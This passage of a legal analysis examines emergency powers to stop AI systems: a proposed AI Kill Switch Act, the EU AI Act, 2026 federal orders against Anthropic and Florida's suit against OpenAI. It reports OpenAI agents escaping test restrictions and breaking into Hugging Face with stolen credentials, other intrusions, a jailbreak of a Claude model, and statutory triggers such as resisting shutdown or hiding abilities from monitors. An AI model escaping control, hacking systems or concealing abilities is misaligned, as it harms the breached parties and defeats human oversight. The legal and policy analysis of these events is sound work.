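| TikTok Act | After 270 days | One appeals court, within 165 days | Yes, but both courts let the date stand | A sale that the president approves |
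| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | As ordered | Request to the Secretary within 48 hours, appeals court within 60 days | Not stated | Not stated |
| EU AI Act, Commission measure | As ordered | EU General Court, within two months | Yes | Not stated |

Of these laws, the Mine Act most strictly limits a court's power to delay an order, and it also sets some of the narrowest conditions for issuing one. Congress seems to have balanced the two, since an order covers only the dangerous part of a mine and lasts only as long as the danger. Officials don't have to prove any such condition under the TikTok Act, because Congress named TikTok in the law.

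### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress has not given any U.S. agency a specific power to stop a running AI system. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic relied on export controls. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced on July 23, 2026, would give such a power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop the system from producing output, cut off its users and shut it down.

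The Secretary could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The others require no injury and include interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

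This trigger applies too late and is too loosely defined. It requires an incident to have happened, whereas a mine inspector can act on a danger before it hurts anyone. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which is broader than the posted text. Yet the bill's definition of loss of control could cover trivial cases, since AI systems often do things their developers did not intend. A developer could reasonably argue in court that Congress cannot have meant every such case. The bill does require the Secretary's response to be proportionate, which would help a judge reject the most extreme uses.

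The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which developers deliberately probe a system for flaws. The bill's supporters cited the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). But the OpenAI agents responsible were in an internal test when they broke out onto the open internet, so the exception might cover that breach. The government could reply that the test stopped being a controlled one when they escaped. Congress could avoid that argument by specifying that the exception ends when a system leaves the test environment.

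Under the bill's review clause, a company first has 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it. The request does not suspend the order. The Secretary then has five days to respond, and silence counts as a refusal. The FAA's certificate cases have the same time limits, but in those cases a separate board decides whether the emergency is real.

A company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill does not specify whether that court may suspend the order while the case is pending. Judges would probably conclude that it can, because the general statute on federal agencies lets a reviewing court postpone an agency's action to prevent irreparable injury, and Congress has explicitly forbidden such delays when it wanted to, as in the Mine Act. The company would then have to satisfy the ordinary test for a stay. The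 bill also sets no deadline for the court to rule. Unlike the TikTok Act, it does not expressly exclude other courts, though judges usually treat a clause that names one court as exclusive.

A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. That maximum is more than fourteen times the average daily revenue that the smallest company covered by the bill earns from the system. A company with more than $7.3 billion in annual revenue would take in more each day than the maximum fine. The government could not rely on the fine alone against a company that large, but the bill also lets it ask a district court for an injunction. A judge would then examine the order before anyone was compelled to obey it, much as happens when a mine operator ignores an inspector.

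The bill is weakest on reopening. An order has no expiry date, and the Secretary does not have to say what the developer must fix or who will check the repair. Perez finds the same gap in the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed, none of which fully specifies when operation may resume. One provision would at least make reopening possible by requiring the developer to preserve records of the model's operation and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This would also make a stay harder to win, because a company that can switch the same model back on has not lost it permanently.

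### The Commission's power under the EU AI Act

The European Commission has a comparable power over general-purpose AI models, which other products run on. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Perez notes that a provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

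The legal standard for acting is loose here too. The Commission may act "where necessary and appropriate", though it can demand specific safety measures based on an evaluation only if that evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to comment first. If the matter is too urgent for that, it can act and then hear the provider as soon as possible.

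A provider that the Commission orders to withdraw a model can challenge the decision before the EU's General Court within two months. Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the order stays in force during the suit unless the provider persuades the court to suspend it. Under the German rule that helped RWE at Biblis, a suit suspends the order by default.

The test resembles the American one. The provider must show that it has a plausible case, that it will suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and that its interests outweigh the public's. Financial loss alone rarely counts as irreparable harm. In February 2024 the General Court's president refused to suspend the Commission's decision to place ByteDance under the Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest online platforms, because the company had not shown that the matter was urgent. In September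 2023 Amazon won a suspension of its duty to publish a database of its advertisements, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed that six months later.

Those companies could keep operating while they complied. A developer ordered to withdraw its main model might have a stronger claim of irreparable harm, particularly if it would permanently lose customers to a competitor. The Commission also cannot press the stop button that the AI Act requires in high-risk systems. Perez observes that only the businesses using a system and the people assigned to oversee it can press it.

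### The cost of a mistaken order

The main objection to all these laws is that a fast order based on thin evidence is more likely to be wrong, and that a wrong order does more harm when judges cannot suspend it. Three of the surface-mining orders in *Hodel* were wrong, and so were the two mine orders that the Commission overturned in 1991. An AI shutdown would also affect people outside the dispute, a concern TechRepublic raised about businesses that depend on the models the AI Kill Switch Act would cover.

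A hasty stop can even cause an accident. In July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, when its locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off the engine, as railway instructions directed. Perez explains that this left no running locomotive to supply the air brakes, and the engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train. It rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. For AI, the bill requires the Secretary to consider whether shutting down a system could disrupt critical infrastructure when writing the general rules on shutdown capability. It does not repeat this requirement for emergency orders.

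Supporters of emergency powers can answer that a quick review after the closure limits the damage from a mistaken order. In the chlorine plant example, closure costs the owner $400,000 a day. If the order is mistaken, waiting 90 days for a court costs the owner $36 million, but an independent reviewer who can reopen the plant after five days reduces that to $2 million, and the town is protected during the review. Quick review works best when the reviewer can understand the evidence in that time. An inspector's methane reading is easy to check, but a claim that an AI system has hidden its abilities might take weeks to test, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

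Automatic expiry is a useful safeguard because the government must act to keep a facility closed. Under the surface-mining law, an order expires if officials do not hold a hearing within 30 days. The danger may outlast the deadline, but a legislature can allow renewals, provided each one needs fresh reasons. Without that condition, an official can keep issuing short orders, replacing each before a court rules on it, as the energy secretary did with the Campbell coal plant.

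A regulator can also reduce the harm from a mistaken order by ordering less than a full closure. In 2023 the federal car-safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their driver-assistance feature. Tesla made the correction with a software update, and every car stayed on the road. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow similar steps, such as suspending one pattern of use. A partial order is safe only if someone can tell which part of the system is dangerous, and the FAA could not identify that part of the MAX in March 2019.

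## Two federal orders against Anthropic in 2026

In June 2026 a US government order caused Anthropic to take two AI models offline in a single evening. The government acted under export-control law, which restricts what foreigners may receive from the United States, without any emergency statute like those that cover mines and aircraft. No court ruled on the order before the models came back online.

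Earlier in the year, the government had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. This procurement ban restricted what the government and its contractors could buy, but it did not shut down Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, which stayed available to everyone else. Anthropic sued ten days after the ban began, and the two courts that examined the government's reasons disagreed about them.

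### The export directive of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. According to Perez, it was the same model as Claude Mythos 5 with added classifiers, programs that detected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and sent them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use it.

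At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to an Axios headline cited by Perez, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown.

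The government has not published the directive. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company understood that someone had shown officials a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it.

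Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence. It said the demonstration it reviewed showed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

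Outsiders can only infer the government's side, but it has a reasonable case. Anthropic had thought the model too dangerous to release without classifiers. If a user could get past them, foreign intelligence services and criminals might have the restricted abilities three days after the launch. A jailbreak had so far exposed only minor flaws, but it could still expose worse ones. Officials may also have had evidence they could not share without revealing how they got it.

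Access resumed in stages, ending with Fable's worldwide return on July 1, nineteen days after the directive. By then, Perez reports, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated method. So there was a problem to fix, but that does not show whether it was serious enough to justify cutting off hundreds of millions of people with 90 minutes' notice.

### What a court could have reviewed

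No lawsuit over the directive seems to have become public, and Perez's account mentions none. Anthropic complied the same day and worked with the government to restore access.

Perez notes that the government never stated the directive's legal basis. The Commerce Department, which issued it, gets most of its export powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That Act exempts nearly all decisions under it from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on federal agencies. Hornbeck used those provisions to challenge the Gulf drilling moratorium as arbitrary and capricious. A company facing an export order usually cannot make that argument, even if the government's reasons are weak. It can appeal within the Commerce Department, but the order stays in force unless the official hearing the appeal suspends it.

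Some claims survive the exemption, including a claim that the department exceeded its powers. Anthropic could have made that claim by arguing that answering a question is not an export. The 2018 Act covers sending goods, software or technology abroad, and releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States. Someone who uses Fable gets an answer, while the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters doubted whether existing law covered such access. The government could reply that some answers, such as working code for breaking into a computer, are themselves technology.

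Anthropic might have lost even with the better reading of the statute. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court called a claim of this kind, brought outside the normal review process, "essentially a Hail Mary pass" and said it succeeds only if an agency has plainly gone beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition.

A due process claim looks stronger. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by Chinese nationals, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Although the statute barred courts from reviewing his decision, the D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Anthropic could have asked for the same. But under *Hodel*, officials can act first in an emergency and hold the hearing afterward, so a judge might have ordered the government to explain itself while leaving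 the models offline.

The outcome of a free speech challenge would have been harder to predict. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a license before publishing encryption code. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. A judge considering Fable would also have had to consider the TikTok ruling, in which the Supreme Court accepted the government's prediction about a foreign threat.

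### Why Anthropic complied

Enbridge ignored Michigan's notice for years because it faced no penalty until a court ruled. By contrast, a willful violation of the export statute can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and a violation that isn't willful can still bring a civil penalty of more than $300,000. If each foreign user counted as one violation, leaving Fable open to 10,000 foreign users could have cost Anthropic more than $3 billion. The company would have risked that on an untested argument about the meaning of "export".

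A lawsuit might not have been any faster than negotiation. In its case over the procurement ban, Anthropic won an injunction 17 days after suing. At that pace, a suit filed on June 12 would have produced a ruling on June 29, two days before Fable's worldwide return. A restraining order could have come sooner, but only if a judge had been willing to override a national security claim with almost no evidence from either side.

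Anthropic also still had business with the government, including the Mythos program for cyber-defenders. OpenAI seems to have made a similar calculation that month. Perez reports that it delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request, although the arrangement rested on voluntary agreements. The government got both companies to comply even though Executive Order 14,409, which the president had signed a week before the Fable directive, gave no official the power to halt a model.

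### The ban on federal use

The earlier dispute was about what the military could do with Claude. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used a version of Claude called Claude Gov since March 2025. That fall it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, for which it did not think Claude was reliable enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

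On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

The next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designations on March 3 under two procurement statutes, section 3252 of the military code and section 4713, which is part of the Federal Acquisition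 Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had used two statutes, as Lawfare explains. Challenges under the 2018 Act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed one case there. It filed the other in San Francisco on March 9 to challenge the section 3252 designation and the two social media orders.

Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. She reasoned that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Because the measures went much further than that, she concluded that officials had probably meant to punish Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained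 dozens of factual errors.

The injunction restored the situation that had existed before the orders. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from lawfully switching to a competitor. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay.

### The August judgment

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, because the two sides did not dispute the important facts. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government could still win by proving it would have done the same even if the company had said nothing in public.

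The government argued that this was a contract dispute that involved no speech. It said that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that officials acted only when the company rejected a term they considered essential. It also argued that officials would not have kept negotiating after Amodei's public statements if his criticism were the problem.

Lin was not persuaded, mainly because of what officials had written. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In a four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had increased as the company behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years while giving Anthropic a top secret clearance. Nobody recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public.

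The sequence of events also hurt the government's case. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, and Michael wrote the memorandum justifying it the following Monday. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei by email that they were "very close" to a deal. That is hard to reconcile with a belief on his part that Anthropic might sabotage military systems.

The government's technical case also failed. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the model is running on Pentagon systems. (An order telling Anthropic to shut down Claude would therefore not switch off those copies.) The government then argued that Anthropic might hide a harmful change in a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new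 model before using it, and that officials had conceded Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models.

She held that the government had also violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond before acting. Anthropic could easily have corrected the misunderstanding about remote access. As at Biblis, officials had skipped a hearing that would have forced them to identify the specific danger. They had no urgent reason to skip it, since they were giving themselves six months to stop using the product.

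The designation failed under the statute as well. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin held that a supplier openly insisting on contract terms did not fit that description. Hegseth had not shown that he considered less intrusive measures. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. Section 3252 also did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

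The government won on some points. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not developed the argument enough. She also ruled for several agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none at all.

The judge refused to delay her permanent injunction by seven days because the government had been under the preliminary one for five months without identifying any harm. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank allied with the administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of its product.

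### The D.C. Circuit's opposite result

The D.C. Circuit gave that concern more weight. On April 8, three judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they reviewed it, but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. Lin had instead treated the loss of free speech as irreparable harm in itself.

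Anthropic was therefore shut out of Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies. MeriTalk reported at the time that contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

On September 25 the court upheld the section 4713 designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on differences between the statutes. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority did not think "manipulate" required a bad motive, so training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation by Anthropic.

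This was the government's best argument. A military commander needs to know that a system will follow instructions, however good its supplier's intentions. The court noted that Claude had already refused some requests from government users. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports, but the majority thought that the company could still influence future versions of Claude through training.

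The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy, and that prompt notice with a chance to contest the decision satisfied due process. It considered any procedural mistakes harmless because a response from Anthropic would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That last point seems weak to me, because it excuses officials from hearing the other side when they are already determined to act, which is when they most need to hear it.

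Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the Act to protect the government from threats such as foreign sabotage, and that a contractor would now have to accept a secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. Her objection is serious because nearly every supplier builds limits into its products. The majority's reading gives the Pentagon a good reason to avoid Claude, but it also lets officials attach a damaging label to a company that has openly said what it will not sell.

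On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. The designation remains in force in the meantime.

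### What separated the orders

| | Export directive | Social media orders and section 3252 | Section 4713 designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stopped | Foreign nationals' use of two models, and in practice everyone's | Federal use of Claude, and contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Use of Claude in Pentagon systems and contract work |
| Time to comply | 90 minutes, by Axios's account | Immediately, with up to six months to phase out existing use | 180 days to remove it |
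| Stated reason | A jailbreak, with no details given | Anthropic's refusal of "all lawful uses", its rhetoric and a loss of trust | Limits trained into Claude that might disrupt operations |
| Temporary relief | No known request | Injunction after 17 days | Refused |
| Result | Models returned after 19 days | Permanent injunction | Upheld, with a rehearing request pending |

There was far more written evidence against the administration in the procurement dispute than in June. If Hegseth and Trump had said only that the Pentagon needed a model without restrictions, Lin would have had much less reason to find retaliation. In June the government put almost nothing in writing that outsiders could see. Anthropic might have suspected that officials were still punishing it, but would have had trouble proving that from a letter without details.

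The orders also gave Anthropic different amounts of time to respond. The phase-out let it keep serving most customers while it gathered evidence and sued. The export directive took effect before lawyers could have drafted a complaint, and the models were available again before an ordinary case would have made much progress.

Lin's and Katsas's rulings are partly compatible, because Lin reviewed a much broader set of measures. A narrow decision not to use a product is easier to explain as a purchasing choice than a ban that covers contractors' unrelated business. But the two courts drew different conclusions about the motive behind designations that Hegseth signed on the same day. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes that the government only had to win once to create risks for companies that rely on Claude. An official who expects a lawsuit can issue one order under several statutes, and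 the company may have to win in a different court for each statute.

### Federal authority after *Loper Bright* and the tariff case

A future administration that wanted to halt a dangerous AI system might try these improvised powers again or use emergency economic powers. Two recent Supreme Court rulings have made courts less willing to accept the government's own view of its authority.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. For the previous forty years, they had often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Congress can still leave decisions to an agency's discretion, but judges decide how far that discretion extends.

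*Loper Bright* does not guarantee that a company will win. The D.C. Circuit read "manipulate" according to what it considered the word's plain meaning, which favored the Pentagon. The government could also argue that *Loper Bright* does not apply to export decisions, because it interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, from which those decisions are largely exempt. A judge might answer that deciding what a statute means is a court's job under any law.

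The tariff case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president respond to unusual foreign threats after declaring an emergency. President Trump had relied on the law's power to "regulate" imports when he imposed tariffs on most countries. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the law does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a president claiming such an extraordinary power needs clear authorization from Congress, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. The other three justices in the majority thought the ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the case.

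A developer could use *Learning Resources* to argue that Congress never clearly gave the president power to shut down a major American technology. The government would have a good reply, because the 1977 law, which does not mention tariffs, expressly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" certain transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. An order to stop serving foreign customers would be much closer to those words than a tariff was.

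An order to stop serving Americans would have a weaker legal basis, because the law requires a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property or transaction. The law also protects the exchange of "information or informational materials". Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania relied partly on that protection when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. A developer would argue that a model's answers are information, while the government would compare a model that can break into computers to a tool or a weapon.

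Even an unlawful emergency order might last long enough to serve its purpose. The trade court ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but a stay kept them in force for almost nine more months, until the Supreme Court's decision. A halt meant to give officials three weeks to examine a model could end before any appeals court considered it.

Procurement law is the weakest basis for a shutdown. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the Pentagon can exclude a wide range of products from its own systems and contract work, and losing that business can hurt a company badly. But the power does not cover a model that a developer sells to the public or runs for its own research. When Hegseth tried to use it to impose a boycott of Anthropic's private business, Lin held that he had no authority to do so.

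Export control is the most effective of these powers in practice, because an order can bind immediately and a court has few grounds for reviewing it. But the directive cut off American users in June only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreign users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. A developer that does so could comply with the next directive by cutting off only foreign users. It could also keep running a dangerous system inside its own laboratory, as long as no foreign employee had access.

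## Whether a state could stop an AI system

On September 28, 2026, Florida asked a state court to bar OpenAI from developing new AI models without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. The federal orders against Anthropic restricted who could use or buy its models, but left the company free to train new ones. Florida wants to halt development at a company based in San Francisco, and it relies mainly on a consumer-protection law.

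### The lawsuit behind the motion

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. Prosecutors had reviewed ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and wounded six, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

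Florida had no broad AI law for Uthmeier to enforce. According to a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, a proposed AI bill of rights passed the state Senate earlier in the year but died in the House, whose speaker preferred to leave the subject to the federal government. Uthmeier therefore used general laws that cover any business. His main claim is under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. He also alleges negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

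These theories lead to different remedies. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges, in its deception claim, that OpenAI advertises ChatGPT as reliable and safe for families when it often gets things wrong. If Florida proves that, a judge would naturally order OpenAI to change its advertising or add warnings. Florida would have a much harder time using misleading advertising to justify a ban on training the next model.

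A defective-design claim concerns the product itself, but it usually leads to damages for people the product has injured. OpenAI also disputes that ChatGPT is a product. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company made that argument in October in three private suits over the same shooting. A federal judge in Florida rejected a similar argument in 2025, at an early stage of a mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge let the design claims proceed where they concerned how the app worked and not the ideas it expressed.

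Public nuisance is the legal theory best suited to closing a facility. It covers unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as clean air or safe roads, and a judge can order the defendant to end the interference. But some courts have refused to extend it to the sale of lawful products. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson partly for that reason.

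### What would stop and what would continue

WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) lists the six things Florida wants OpenAI to do while the case is pending:

- develop no new models until an independent third party has approved the safeguards
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT
- collect no data from children under 13 unless it has strong age checks and a parent's verified consent
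- stop marketing ChatGPT as safe, reliable or accurate, and warn users of its risks each time they log in
- stop ChatGPT from presenting itself as having feelings, consciousness or the capacity to think, including by using first-person language
- stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

Florida has asked in a motion for an interruption in development at OpenAI. Adults in the state could keep using ChatGPT, and OpenAI's existing models could stay active, according to *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026) in The Blaze, a conservative outlet. The article also points out that the motion would not affect Claude, Gemini or Grok. OpenAI's competitors could use the interruption to catch up.

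A judge who granted the first request would have to decide what counts as a new model, because OpenAI might be training one from scratch, adjusting an old one or running experiments that never become a product. The judge would also have to decide who may approve the safeguards and by what standard. Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, so "independent approval" alone would probably be too vague to enforce.

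### The evidence about escaped agents

Much of the motion concerns children, but its argument for halting development is based on incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions. According to WPTV's account of the motion, agents in training discovered in May that they could use an internal administrative program to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaw, but a new group of agents, launched on July 8, found the method again. More than 500 agents then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

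The motion also cites a May attack on RubyGems, a service for software developers. Researchers did not link the attack to OpenAI's agents until September. Another agent got into an Australian government health website in June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told Australia on September 10 through a routine disclosure inbox.

Florida supports this with warnings from people at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, a new board member, wrote that he saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Altman told the UN Security Council on September 23 that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that they can keep them under human control. The motion claims that OpenAI's leaders have "asked the government to tie them to the mast" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models*).

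These statements are useful evidence that the danger is real, because OpenAI can hardly dismiss its own board member as ignorant, but they don't show that OpenAI broke a Florida law. Someone can think an industry needs regulation without conceding that a judge may impose it under a deceptive trade statute.

Timing is also a problem for Florida, because it filed its complaint before the Hugging Face attack, and temporary relief is supposed to protect what a plaintiff could win at trial on the claims it has made. Uthmeier could amend the complaint, or argue that negligence and public nuisance already cover careless training. If he argues the latter, he would still need to connect the training to Florida. The known victims of the agents' break-ins include a software company and Australia's government. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that most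 incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

### OpenAI's pause

Three days before the motion, OpenAI had announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, cited the pause in response to Florida and said training would resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards. He said OpenAI wanted rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

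Both sides can use the pause in their arguments. OpenAI can say that a judge need not forbid what the company has already stopped. In the Gulf drilling case, the appeals court refused the government a stay because no company seemed likely to resume drilling. Florida can reply that OpenAI could restart whenever it likes, and that an order does the company little harm while it isn't training. The practical difference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, is that OpenAI would decide for itself when the safeguards were good enough, whereas Florida wants an outsider to decide.

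### Ten weeks in federal court

OpenAI moved the case to federal court on July 2, and Florida asked on July 10 to have it sent back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Uthmeier had prepared for the move in his complaint, which asserts no federal claims, disclaims any that might be read into it, and cites federal statutes only as evidence of public policy.

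Judge Aileen Cannon returned the case to state court in September. She found that it was still a state consumer-protection case even where Florida relied on violations of a federal law, and that "complete preemption" did not apply, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Complete preemption is a rare doctrine under which federal law replaces state law so thoroughly that a court treats a state claim as federal from the start. OpenAI can still raise ordinary preemption as a defense in state court, so the ruling does not establish that federal law leaves Florida free to regulate the company.

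This dispute took about ten weeks, while the same kind of dispute over Line 5 took more than four years. The return to state court may also make an injunction easier to win. Uthmeier argues that because the Florida statute expressly allows injunctions, he has to show only that he is likely to win, not that there would be irreparable harm. The US Supreme Court rejected a similarly relaxed standard for the federal labor board in *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney* (2024), but that ruling concerned federal courts applying a federal statute.

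Under Florida's rules, the judge can also excuse the state from posting a bond, the money that normally compensates a defendant if an injunction was wrongly granted. Without a bond, OpenAI would bear most of the losses from a wrongful injunction. It could appeal the injunction immediately and ask for a stay.

The motion was before Judge Heather Beato on October 6, according to The Blaze. The Journal's article, published later that month, mentioned no ruling.

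### Why the December 2025 order does not bind Florida

The Trump administration opposes this sort of state action. In December 2025, the president declared in an executive order that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" and called for one national standard in place of "50 discordant state ones", as quoted by the Hindustan Times. The order did not cancel any state law and could not have done so by itself.

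The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, federal laws and treaties, but an executive order is only an instruction from the president to federal officials. It can displace a state's law only if Congress or the Constitution gave the president that power. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), after President George W. Bush told state courts to comply with an international court's judgment about Mexican citizens on death row. The Court held that his memorandum did not bind Texas, even though the United States had a treaty obligation to comply.

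A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law with a regulation, but it too needs authority from Congress. The December order told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law on deception overrides state requirements. Opponents could challenge any resulting rule by arguing that the agency had no power to make it.

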